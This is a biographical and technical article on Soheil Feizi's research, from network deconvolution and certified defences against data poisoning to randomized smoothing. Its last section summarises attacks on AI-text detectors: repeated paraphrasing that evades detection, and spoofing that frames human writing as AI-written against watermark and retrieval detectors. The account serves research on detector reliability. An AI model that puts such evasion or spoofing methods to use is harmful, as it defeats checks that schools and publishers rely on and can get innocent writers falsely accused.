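# Soheil Feizi: Career and Research from MIT to the University of Maryland's Reliable AI Lab

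## Education and network research at MIT, up to 2016

Soheil Feizi is a computer scientist who directs the Reliable AI Lab at the University of Maryland, College Park, where he is an associate professor, and who founded the company RELAI. The lab and the company both work on AI reliability, meaning whether an AI system keeps working correctly on inputs and in situations its developers did not test. One common failure is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an image classifier may mislabel a photograph of a dog after pixel changes too faint to see.

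### Degrees and theses

The University of Maryland's profile *Soheil Feizi* lists a bachelor's degree from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran (2008), a master's from MIT (2010) and an MIT doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science, with a minor in mathematics (2016). At MIT, Feizi worked mostly on information theory, signal processing and the statistics of networks. Machine learning became his main focus later, at Stanford and Maryland.

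Muriel Médard, an information theorist known for work on network coding, supervised Feizi's master's thesis, *Network functional compression* (2010). Ordinary compression lets a receiver rebuild the original data, but in functional compression the receiver needs only the value of some function of the data, so the senders can leave out whatever does not affect that value. For example, if two sensors each hold a whole number from 0 to 7 and the receiver needs to know only whether the sum is odd or even, each sensor can send its number's parity in one bit instead of the full number in three.

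Feizi's thesis treats this as a graph-colouring problem. Each value a source can produce becomes a node, and a line joins two values whenever confusing them could change the function's result. The sender colours the nodes so that no joined pair shares a colour, then transmits the colour instead of the value. Two colours suffice for the parity example. The most efficient scheme of this kind uses the colouring with the lowest entropy, whose colours take the fewest bits on average. Finding that colouring is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known for every case, but Feizi identified special cases that are tractable, including the one where every combination of source values can occur. The thesis also shows that, in a tree-shaped network with independent sources, reaching the theoretical minimum generally requires the intermediate nodes to compute. Relaying bits is enough only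 for a restricted family of functions and sources.

This is probably the thesis that won Feizi the Ernst Guillemin award. The Maryland profile lists the award without a thesis or a year, but MIT EECS's *EECS 2026 Awards* (2026) describes it as a prize for an outstanding master's thesis in electrical engineering, and Feizi wrote only one master's thesis. The year of the award is unconfirmed, though 2010 or soon after would fit.

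The doctoral thesis, *On the analysis of complex networks* (2016), is much larger and looser, at nearly 500 pages. Médard supervised it jointly with Manolis Kellis, a computational biologist at MIT. The first part is about inferring which variables are linked from measurements of many of them, such as the activity of thousands of genes. The second part is about analysing networks that are already known, with one chapter on matching the nodes of two networks, one on tracing a spreading signal back to its source (with a test on the social news site Digg), and two on finding clusters.

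The last part is about the design of communication systems rather than biology. Two of its chapters combine compressive sensing, a way of recovering a signal from few measurements, with coding for wireless networks. The other two describe a sampling scheme in which recent samples determine when to take the next one. Because the receiver can work out the timing from those samples, the sender need not transmit time stamps. Feizi tried the scheme on heart recordings.

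Network matching, a fairly typical example of this work, can help biologists find which fly gene plays the role of a given human gene, based on the genes each is linked to. Earlier practical methods maximised the number of links that matched across the two species. In *Learning (from) Networks*, a talk from the end of the doctorate, Feizi (2015) pointed out that such methods ignore mismatches and proposed subtracting them. The exact problem is NP-hard, so Feizi and colleagues solved a relaxed version using eigenvectors and then converted the result into a one-to-one matching. On networks of 19,088 human and 12,897 fly genes, their method produced the fewest mismatches of the methods compared and the second-highest number of matches. Gerald Quon and Ali Jadbabaie worked on this project with Feizi and the two advisers. Luke O'Connor, then a doctoral student at Harvard, co-authored the clustering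 work.

Feizi's thesis included Network Maximal Correlation, a method for finding nonlinear relationships among many variables. Ordinary correlation picks up only straight-line relationships. An older measure, maximal correlation, also catches curved ones by first transforming each of two variables with whatever function makes the pair correlate most strongly. Applied separately to every link in a network, however, it gives each variable a different transformation for each link, which is hard to interpret and prone to fitting noise. Network Maximal Correlation allows one transformation per variable and chooses them all together to maximise the total correlation over the network. Feizi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method recovers the true pattern of dependence when the data are unknown one-to-one distortions of jointly Gaussian variables. In data on glioma, a brain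 cancer, it found a group of linked genes that the linear network lacked. More than 80% of the patients in whom those genes were highly active survived less than two years. The paper, by Feizi, Ali Makhdoumi, Ken Duffy, Kellis and Médard, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Network Science and Engineering* in 2017 and won the journal's best paper award for 2019 (MIT, *IEEE TNSE Best Paper Award*, 2019).

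### Network deconvolution

The most disputed work of the period also dates from graduate school. In *Network deconvolution as a general method to distinguish direct dependencies in networks*, Feizi, Marbach and colleagues (2013) addressed a problem in almost any network built from correlations. If gene A drives gene B and gene B drives gene C, A and C will rise and fall together even though neither acts directly on the other. In MIT News' *Researchers develop new method for understanding network connections*, Kellis gave the example of a son who comes along to several genomics conferences and so appears to belong to the field. Network deconvolution is a method for separating direct links from those that only reflect a shared neighbour.

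It starts from a model of how the false links arise. Let G be a matrix, a square table of numbers, holding the strength of every direct link. An indirect effect that runs through one intermediate node has a strength equal to the product of the two links along the way, and the matrix G² collects all such two-step effects. G³ collects the three-step effects, and so on. The observed matrix is then the sum over paths of every length:

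G_obs = G + G² + G³ + … = G(I − G)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum settles to a finite value only if the eigenvalues of G, the factors by which the matrix stretches its own characteristic directions, all lie between −1 and 1. Given that, a line of algebra turns the equation round:

G = G_obs(I + G_obs)⁻¹

Under the model, the direct matrix G and the observed matrix G_obs have the same eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue λ of G becomes λ/(1 − λ) in G_obs. The 2013 algorithm therefore decomposes G_obs into its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, replaces each eigenvalue μ with μ/(1 + μ), and reassembles the matrix to recover G.

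For example, in a chain of three nodes, A–B–C, where both real links have strength 0.5, the observed link between A and B is 0.5 for the direct step, plus 0.25 for the three-step routes (A–B–A–B and A–B–C–B), plus 0.125 for the five-step routes, and so on, for a total of 1. The observed link between B and C is also 1. A and C have no direct link, but the two-step route contributes 0.25, the four-step routes 0.125, and so on, for a total of 0.5. Paths that return to their starting node also give each node a link to itself, so the diagonal entries of G_obs are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. I + G_obs therefore has the rows (1.5, 1, 0.5), (1, 2, 1) and (0.5, 1, 1.5), and its inverse has the rows (1, −0.5, 0), (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 1). Subtracting that inverse from I recovers G exactly, with 0.5 on the two real links and zero between A and C.

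In this toy case a simple cut-off would have worked just as well, since the false link is weaker than the real ones. A cut-off can fail in networks with links of very different strengths, because two strong links in a row can produce a false link stronger than a weak real one.

Feizi and colleagues tested the method in three settings. The first was DREAM5, a community contest in reconstructing gene regulatory networks, where results were checked against known regulatory links. The second was a set of 15 proteins. Amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to mutate together over evolution, so comparing related sequences can help reveal the fold, but chains of contacts obscure the signal in the way the model describes. The third was a network of scientists who had written papers together. The researchers gave the method only who had published with whom and tested whether it could recover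 the strength of each collaboration, which Newman's method calculates from the number of joint papers and the number of authors on each. They reported success in all three settings and presented deconvolution as a general tool for network science. Kellis told MIT News it seemed surprising to be introducing "such a foundational operation on networks" so late.

### The critique and the corrigendum

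In February 2014 the computational biologist Lior Pachter and his student Nicolas Bray attacked the paper in a series of blog posts. According to *Lior Pachter, biological networks, and the future of science*, a post on the blog of the bioinformatics company Seven Bridges, their technical charges were that others could not reproduce the methods, and that the mathematics differed from the authors' description and was less generally useful than the authors claimed. The authors replied, and Bray and Pachter answered the reply. Much of the public argument that followed was about manners. The Seven Bridges writer, who had a degree in mathematics, suspected this was because almost nobody in the field understood all the issues involved, and did not claim to understand them all either.

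Fourteen months later the journal printed a correction. Feizi, Marbach and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigendum*, which makes no mention of the blog posts, replaced six performance figures:

| Measure | Reported in 2013 | Corrected in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over mutual information and correlation, DREAM5 overall | 59% | 66% |
| The same, simulated DREAM5 data only | 53% | 61% |
| Gain over ARACNE, an established method for pruning indirect links | 75% | 87% |
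| Gain over the DREAM5 community network | 22% | 25% |
| Discrimination between touching and non-touching amino acids | 15% (fivefold) | 22% (sevenfold) |
| Agreement with Newman's collaboration strengths (R²) | 0.76 | 0.74 |

All six errors came from the step in which the method rescales the observed matrix, before applying the formula, to keep the eigenvalues within bounds. The paper's supplement specified scaling by the largest eigenvalue of the direct network, but the published figures used the largest eigenvalue of the observed network.

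Five of the six original figures had understated the method's performance, and the conclusions did not change. Still, the corrigendum supports part of the complaint about reproducibility, because a reader who followed the printed equation in 2013 would not have gotten the printed numbers. The protein result also looks less dramatic in absolute terms than "sevenfold" suggests, since discrimination started at 3%.

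The correction does not address the objection about generality, which Sulaimanov and Koeppl (2016) took up in a journal article with small worked examples, *Graph reconstruction using covariance-based methods*. Statisticians could already look for direct links using partial correlation, which measures how two variables relate when all the others are held fixed and is computed from the inverse of the covariance matrix. Sulaimanov and Koeppl show that for Gaussian variables the covariance matrix is a sum over paths, much as in the 2013 model, but with an added identity matrix and a rescaling of rows and columns that the 2013 equation lacks. The 2013 model therefore does not describe covariance or correlation matrices in general, although the 2013 paper uses such matrices as input in many applications.

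A second objection is that the 2013 implementation sets the diagonal entries to zero, although the model requires them to be non-zero because every link allows a round trip. Sulaimanov and Koeppl call this an inconsistency but say it doesn't affect the pattern of recovered links. That seems too generous. In the A–B–C example, zeroing the diagonal and applying the formula as it stands gives the false link a strength of 2 and the two real links −2, which are equal in magnitude. The result depends a good deal on scaling, since multiplying the matrix by 0.4 beforehand mostly fixes this, leaving about 0.06 on the false link and 0.45 on the real ones.

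Zeroing the diagonal also brings the method very close to the older tool. If the input is a correlation matrix, whose diagonal is all ones, removing the diagonal and adding I restores the original matrix. Without scaling, the formula returns I minus the inverse correlation matrix, and the off-diagonal entries are partial correlations up to a rescaling. Scaling by a factor below 1 blends the correlation matrix with the identity before inverting it, a standard remedy when data are scarce. This doesn't make the output wrong, but it does make the operation look less new than Feizi and his coauthors suggested, at least for this kind of input.

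The third objection concerns the scaling factor. Sulaimanov and Koeppl derive values for it at which deconvolution removes a real link and keeps the false ones. In a simulated chain of six nodes, factors between 0.5 and 1.5 made most kinds of indirect link easier to tell from direct ones, but not third-order links, and factors between 1.5 and 2 helped with none. They also found that deconvolution sharpened the contrast where direct links were already stronger, but failed where some indirect links were stronger to begin with, which is where a user would most want help.

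These tiny artificial networks show that the method can fail, but not how often. The evidence in its favor is the gains on DREAM5, a shared benchmark, and a panel added in the 2015 correction that shows how performance there holds up under different scaling values. Network deconvolution seems to be a useful heuristic for cleaning up some correlation networks, but the word "general" in the paper's title seems too strong.

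### Later use in genetics

Biologists continued to use network deconvolution. *Widening the landscape of transcriptional regulation of green algal photoprotection* (2023) used it as one of several methods for inferring an algal gene network. The researchers chose the scaling factor in a practical, if not principled, way, starting at 0.9 and lowering it in steps of 0.05 until the result met the eigenvalue condition.

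*Combining Mendelian randomization and network deconvolution for inference of causal networks* (Lin, Xue and Pan, 2023) applies the deconvolution formula to genetic data. Mendelian randomization uses genetic variants as natural experiments to estimate whether one trait, such as body-mass index, causes another, such as heart disease. This gives the total effect, including whatever passes through other traits. Lin and colleagues estimated total effects for every pair among 17 traits and diseases, then used the formula to extract the direct ones. In the resulting network, for example, LDL cholesterol kept a direct effect on coronary artery disease after they accounted for the other traits.

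Their paper cites and responds to the 2014 blog critique. They argue that the central equation is a long-established definition of total effects in the statistics of linear causal models. This argument defends the mathematics but weakens the claim to novelty. They consider the comparison with partial correlation irrelevant to their setting, which has few traits and very large samples. They consider most of the other criticisms inapplicable because they invert the matrix directly and omit the disputed scaling, thresholding and symmetrising steps.

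According to Lin and colleagues, setting the diagonal to zero is correct when the direct network has no loops, but wrong when traits feed back on one another. In simulations with loops, the zero-diagonal version could miss the true direct effects even with large samples. They instead estimate the diagonal from the data, updating it and the direct network in turn until both stop changing. The undirected links in the 2013 correlation networks count as loops in this sense, because an effect can travel along them both ways.

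Three years later, the same group (Lin, Pan and Xue, 2026) described network deconvolution as heuristic and, in *MR2G*, replaced it with a formula derived from an explicit model of traits influencing one another over time. They made the change because, when a network contains feedback loops, the pairwise estimates from Mendelian randomization no longer equal the total effects that the deconvolution formula takes as input. The 2023 approach therefore gave slightly biased answers even with valid genetic variants. In a more realistic simulation with six traits, it also produced many false links involving stroke, but they attribute these mainly to how it selected genetic variants, not to the deconvolution step.

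## From Stanford to Maryland: guarantees for machine learning, 2016 to 2022

After MIT, Feizi was a postdoctoral research scholar at Stanford University until he left for Maryland in the summer of 2018. His start date and host are undocumented, but the host was probably the Stanford information theorist David Tse. Feizi and Tse co-wrote a 2017 paper on generative models, and the Tse Lab's *Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* lists the same line of work among the group's projects.

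### Generative models at Stanford

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to produce samples that resemble real data, usually images. It has two neural networks that train against each other, a generator that turns random numbers into fake samples and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish the fakes from real data. By 2017 GANs were producing impressive images, but they were hard to train, and there was no clear baseline for how good the images should be. In *Understanding GANs* (2017), Feizi, Farnia and colleagues therefore tried them on one of the simplest cases with a known right answer, a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in many dimensions.

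They drew 100,000 samples from a 32-dimensional Gaussian and trained two leading GAN designs on them. In most cases the error had not approached zero after 20,000 passes through the data. Some runs oscillated, others settled on a wrong answer, and the outcome could depend on the initial weights.

They then designed a GAN specifically for Gaussian data. Its generator can only multiply its random input by a matrix, and its discriminator can only compute a quadratic function. They proved that the best solution for this "Quadratic GAN" is principal component analysis, a standard method that summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. Restricting the discriminator also reduced the amount of data needed. With an unrestricted discriminator, the error shrinks as n^(−2/d) for n samples in d dimensions, so halving the error in 32 dimensions takes about 65,000 times as much data. With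 the quadratic discriminator, the error shrinks roughly as √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as much data. Training the Quadratic GAN took less than a second on a laptop.

The result is narrow, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody needs a GAN to fit a Gaussian. Their proof that ordinary training reaches the right answer also applies only under certain conditions. When the generator has fewer random inputs than the data have dimensions, training can get stuck because the generator never leaves the subspace it started in. Still, the paper connects clearly to Feizi's earlier work, since it takes the information theorist's approach of solving a simple model exactly before trusting a complicated one. Feizi, Suh and colleagues (2017) wrote the first version, and Feizi, Farnia and colleagues (2020) published the final one in an IEEE information theory journal.

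### The move to Maryland

Feizi became an assistant professor of computer science at Maryland on 1 July 2018 and also joined the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS). In an interview for the university's *Department welcomes Soheil Feizi as an assistant professor*, Feizi described an interest in how sensitive modern learning methods are to their architecture, random or adversarial noise, and the amount of training data. Feizi's research goal for the first year was to set up a lab and hire students.

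That group is now called the Reliable AI Lab (RAIL). Its founding date is not documented, and the name may well be newer than the group. The name does not appear in the university's announcements of Feizi's awards in 2020 and 2025, but it is on AI Engineer's 2026 speaker page.

The University of Maryland announced its Center for Machine Learning in April 2019, and Feizi became a core faculty member. That summer he held a fellowship at the Simons Institute in Berkeley for an 11-week program on the foundations of deep learning. The institute offers about 16 such fellowships a year, according to the University of Maryland's *Feizi Awarded Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowship* (2019).

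Feizi also helped establish Rising Stars in Machine Learning, a program that at first brought early-career women to campus to present their research and meet others in the field. It was running by March 2020. By January 2025, it was in its sixth year and had expanded to early-stage researchers from underrepresented backgrounds, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Computer Scientist Soheil Feizi Receives Presidential Early Career Award*, which calls Feizi the program's "driving force".

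### Guarantees against poisoned training data

Much of the group's early work was on certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that a model's output will not change under any alteration to its input up to a stated size. According to the abstract of Feizi's June 2020 talk, *Generalizable Adversarial Robustness to Unforeseen Attacks*, practical defences often failed against "adaptive" attacks, which are tailored to the defence, and generalised poorly to kinds of attack they had not been trained against. A guarantee protects against adaptive attacks because it covers every alteration within the stated size. It offers much less protection against unforeseen kinds of attack, since it covers only the kind of alteration it specifies.

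Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data to change its later behaviour. For example, an attacker might post mislabelled pictures on a site from which a company collects training images. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence that limits the damage from each poisoned item.

The method splits the training data into parts using a hash, a fixed rule that turns each item into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided the sum by the number of parts and used the remainder as the part number. With 50 parts, an image whose pixels sum to 300,017 goes into part 17. They then trained a separate model on each part and classified each new image by a vote among the models.

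The rule that assigns each image to a part has to depend only on the image itself. If the method assigned images to parts in turn, inserting one image would move every later image to a different part and could affect all the models. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the images within each part and fixed the random seed. With both conditions met, adding or removing one training image can change only one model's vote.

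Suppose that 30 of 50 models vote "dog" and 12 vote "cat", with the rest scattered. In the worst case each poisoned image turns one "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which cuts the lead by two. After nine such changes the score is 21 to 21. The general formula for the number of changes a prediction is certain to survive is:

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

Here n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the "dog" prediction survives nine insertions or deletions if "dog" has the lower number, and eight if "cat" does. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered image may end up in a different part. A guarantee of nine covers only four altered images.

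Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still classified correctly and certified.

| Data set | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
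| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

The guarantee can never exceed half the number of parts, so having more parts allows a larger guarantee but leaves each model with less training data. This hardly matters for digits, which are easy to classify. With 3,000 parts, each model was trained on about 20 images and was right only half the time, but the vote was right 93% of the time. The loss of accuracy was much greater on CIFAR-10. An accuracy of 70% is poor for that data set, and nine images are less than 0.02% of the training data.

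The guarantee looks better when the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and needs labels only for its own part of the training data. The guarantee held for half of the CIFAR-10 test images with 392 labels changed, compared with 175 for the best earlier method, and accuracy was 89%.

All of these figures come from analyzing each test image separately, as if the attacker could use every allowed poisoned image to change that one prediction. Spoiling many predictions with the same few poisoned images may be harder than the table suggests.

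*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extended the method, and Keivan Rezaei, Kiarash Banihashem, Atoosa Malemir Chegini and Feizi later improved it further with *Run-off Election*. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) addressed how much better any such defence could get. If a learner needs at least n clean examples to be accurate, a training set of N examples can support about N/n parts, and the attacker has to corrupt roughly half of those parts. If the conjecture is true, no defence can beat this by more than a constant factor, provided the models that vote learn from as few examples as possible. Large gains would then have to come from learners that need less data, which fits how much the extra unlabelled images helped on CIFAR-10.

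### Randomized smoothing and its limits

Randomized smoothing protects a trained model against changes to its input. The model labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and the most common label is the answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change many of the labels.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter had turned this into an exact guarantee in 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the top two labels receive shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the answer cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than:

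r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and the vote splits 99% to 1%, then r is about 0.58. The distance r is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

Other ways of measuring an alteration matter too. Researchers often assume an attacker who can change every pixel, but each by only a tiny amount. Mathematicians put both measures in one family, the ℓp norms. Euclidean distance is the case p = 2, and at p = ∞ only the largest single change counts. Cohen and colleagues had asked whether smoothing could give good guarantees across the family. For p above 2 the answer is mostly no, according to Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*.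 They proved that for an image made up of d numbers, the largest possible guarantee shrinks at least as fast as:

σ / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so image size does not affect the guarantee. At p = ∞ the guarantee is divided by the square root of d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the Euclidean guarantee of 0.58 becomes a limit of about 0.010 on the change to each number. That is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ImageNet photographs in the comparison have 150,528 numbers each, and with the same noise and the same vote the limit is about 0.0015, less than half of one step. An image file cannot store a change that small, so the guarantee is useless as a per-pixel limit.

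The proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all d numbers in the image. Random noise with standard deviation σ mostly cancels in the sum, changing it by only about σ√d. An attacker who raises every number by the same small amount ε changes the sum by dε, and so can change the classification once ε is around σ/√d. Real classifiers are not this simple, but a guarantee that relies only on the vote shares has to hold for every classifier with those shares, including this one.

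The result covers noise drawn independently for each number from the same symmetric distribution, which includes most of the usual choices. Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help much. Kumar and colleagues showed that Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best in a broad family, and that uniform noise is worse. A certificate that used more information than the vote shares might escape the limit.

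Neighbouring pixels in a large image repeat much of the same information, so a model might tolerate more noise on large images, which could offset the shrinkage in the guarantees. When Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels, the guarantees did grow with resolution. They considered this case artificial, because people mostly use high-resolution images for tasks that low-resolution ones can't support. When they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, the Euclidean guarantee barely rose, and the guarantees for p above 2 fell almost as fast as the formula predicts. Two data sets are weak evidence for a general trend, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

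Kumar and colleagues suggested adapting the noise to each image to get around this limit. But *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2022 proof that input-dependent smoothing suffers from the same curse. It describes earlier attempts at the problem as inadequate and proposes smoothing in a lower-dimensional space instead. So researchers were still working on the limit four years later. The 2024 paper also credits Kumar and colleagues with showing that the guarantee shrinks with image size in general, but Euclidean distance is an exception to their theorem.

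Even a large guarantee of this kind ensures only that the model's answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. Rotating a photograph or taking it in different light changes many pixels by far more than any of these limits allows, so a certified model can still fail on ordinary inputs that its developers never tried. Certification also takes a lot of computation. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and even then the certificates hold with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

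Feizi's publications have since moved away from guarantees. In the bibliographic database csauthors, 8 of his 21 titles for 2020 indicate a proof or certificate. For 2025, only 1 of 26 does, and most of the others are about language models, image generators and AI agents. The change is large, although titles are a crude measure and one group's choices don't show how the whole field sees this work.

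### Co-authors and federal awards

Alexander Levine was Feizi's most frequent partner on guarantees in this period. Besides the poisoning work, they wrote papers on attacks that change only a few pixels and on adversarial patches, where the attacker controls one small region of the image. Their defence against few-pixel attacks takes a vote among classifications, each made with most of the image hidden. On ImageNet, it certified the median image against changes to 16 pixels, compared with one for the previous method. Deep partition aggregation applies the same idea to training data.

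Aounon Kumar was first author of the work on dimensionality, written with Levine, Feizi and Tom Goldstein, who was also at Maryland. Sahil Singla worked with Feizi on guarantees that come from analysing the network directly instead of adding noise. Cassidy Laidlaw worked with him on attacks, and Kumar and colleagues cite their 2019 paper, *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, among those that broke existing defences. Feizi has mentored more than 23 doctoral students, according to his University of Maryland home page, which does not list their names or later jobs.

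Two federal early-career awards date from these years. The National Science Foundation's CAREER award, announced in March 2020, was for "Information-Theoretic and Statistical Foundations of Generative Models". The University of Maryland's *Feizi Receives NSF CAREER Award to Advance Generative Models in Machine Learning* (2020) put the expected total at $589,000 over five years. The plan followed closely from the Stanford paper. It was to find the right formulation for generative models of high-dimensional data, work out their statistical limits, and develop efficient ways to train them. The grant also supported work outside this plan, and both the poisoning paper and the dimensionality paper acknowledge it. Another NSF award, which the University of Maryland announced alongside one from Meta, was directly for robustness, including how much poisoned data a network can tolerate.

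In February 2022 Feizi received a Young Investigator Award from the Office of Naval Research for work on AI agents that interact with people and carry out tasks with minimal supervision. Feizi was one of 32 recipients that year, according to the University of Maryland's *Feizi Receives ONR Young Investigator Award to Advance Reliable AI* (2022). More than 220 people applied, all of them tenure-track academics. Feizi was then an assistant professor and was probably promoted to associate professor in 2023, since the college tagged its July 2023 announcement of faculty promotions with Feizi's name.

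## AI-generated content, public policy and national awards, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Feizi became known outside computer science for a paper on detecting AI-written text. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and schools and publishers wanted software to identify machine-written text. Feizi wrote *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* with the doctoral students Vinu Sankar Sadasivan, Aounon Kumar and Wenxiao Wang and the master's student Sriram Balasubramanian, and they posted it online on 17 March 2023. The paper argued that detection software was easy to fool and that detection would get harder as language models improved.

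### Attacks on text detectors

The group tested four kinds of detector. The first kind is a neural network trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. "Zero-shot" detectors don't need that training and instead use statistics such as how predictable the text is to a language model. Retrieval detectors search a database of everything a given model has written. Watermark detectors look for a hidden pattern that the model's developer built into its output, usually a slight preference for certain words. One of the watermarks the group attacked also came from Maryland. Tom Goldstein, who had worked with Kumar and Feizi on the limits of randomized smoothing, was a co-author, as Herd notes in *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*.

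The first practical finding was that repeated automatic paraphrasing could substantially reduce detection rates on passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), in many cases with only slight harm to the text's quality. Paraphrasing weakened some detectors less than others.

Sadasivan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make human writing look AI-written. They measured the effect with AUROC, a detector's chance of ranking a random AI-written text above a random human-written one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their attack on the watermark lowered its detector's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.013, which means the detector almost always rated the doctored human text as more AI-like than the real AI text. A similar attack succeeded against the retrieval detector every time. Retrieval matches meaning rather than exact wording, which had made it look like a good defense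 against paraphrasing but also makes it easier to frame an innocent writer.

### The bound and the reply

A better detector may defeat any particular attack, but the paper's theorem applies to every possible detector. It uses total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart the probability distributions of AI and human text are on a scale from 0 to 1. TV is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

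Whatever rule a detector follows, the share of AI texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Plotting the first share against the second and taking the area under the highest permitted curve gives:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Detection is even less useful for a school, which needs very few false accusations. At that TV, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human essays can catch at most 21% of AI-written ones. Catching 90% at the same error rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

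Six other researchers in the same department replied on 10 April, less than four weeks later, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023). They accepted the bound but pointed out that TV depends on how much text the detector sees. If a phrase appears in half of the human posts on a social network and 70% of the AI posts, and nothing else separates them, TV for a single post is 0.2 and the best detector scores only 0.60. Given 25 independent posts from one account, a detector that counts the posts containing the phrase scores about 0.93, and with 100 it scores above 0.99.

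Chakraborty and colleagues proved that if the two distributions differ at all, the TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. They estimated that the number of samples needed for detection grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance requires four times as many samples. Because sentences in one document are not independent, the researchers derived a second formula for that case, in which each related sentence adds less information and the detector needs more of them.

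Their experiments used 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia paragraphs, with matching passages by GPT-2. A simple classifier improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when given two passages from the same source instead of one. Ready-made detectors, tested on several language models, improved from about 0.5 to 0.9 as the text got longer. Paraphrasing reduced one detector's performance by roughly 15%, although longer passages still helped. They also estimated that the best possible detector would improve from 0.58 to 0.97 as it moved from single words to six-word sequences. This result is less convincing because six-word sequences rarely repeat, so two small collections of purely human writing would also look very different by that measure.

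The two papers do not contradict each other mathematically. Chakraborty and colleagues use the same inequality, with the total variation of the whole collection in place of that of one text. The practical question is how much text a detector can get from a single source. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a survey from later in 2023, treats chatbots and Twitter bots as cases where more samples are easy to collect, and a student's essay as one where they are not. A teacher could pool a year of essays by one student, but that would help only if the student had used AI for all of them or none.

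The prediction that detection will get harder over time also depends on the assumption that better language models have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can measure this directly, because there are too many possible texts, and ran two indirect tests. In the first, small neural networks learned an artificial language of three-token sequences, for which the exact TV can be computed, and larger networks came closer to the target. In the second, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups rather than words. TV fell steadily from the smallest of the four GPT-2 models to the largest.

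This is weak evidence for a claim about modern chatbots. Sorting words into groups can only hide differences, so the measured TV is a lower limit on the real one and could fall even if the real one didn't. GPT-2 was also built to imitate its training text, whereas developers train chatbots further to be helpful, which can give them a recognisable style. The assumption is more plausible when someone tunes a model to write like a particular person or group, a case the theorem also covers.

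The simple form of the bound need not limit watermark detection much, because a watermark deliberately makes the model's output differ from human writing. The total variation distance between the two can therefore be close to 1, and so can the upper limit on AUROC. The case against watermarks thus depends mostly on the attacks.

### Revisions and later tests

*Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* went through nearly two years of revision. The abstract of a 2023 version, which the University of Maryland reproduces in its profile of Feizi, announced a "theoretical impossibility result" and called several detectors "not reliable in practical scenarios". Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2025) published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, adding the subtitle "Stress Testing AI Text Detectors Under Various Attacks". Its abstract describes detectors as effective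 in their own settings and calls the theory a "framework" that connects AUROC with total variation distance. The final version also includes attacks on text from Llama 2, which Meta released after the paper first appeared. These attacks also lowered detection rates.

The bound remained, but the surrounding claims became more cautious, which seems right given the reply and the weak evidence on total variation.

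Later tests showed that detectors can be unreliable even when no one is trying to evade them. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes detectors that came close to the best published scores on two standard benchmarks but failed on text from other subject areas and other language models. The paper also examines which features of the writing drove each decision, to test whether the detectors had learned quirks of the data set rather than lasting signs of machine authorship. The detectors were built for the study from hand-chosen linguistic features, so the result may not apply to every commercial product.

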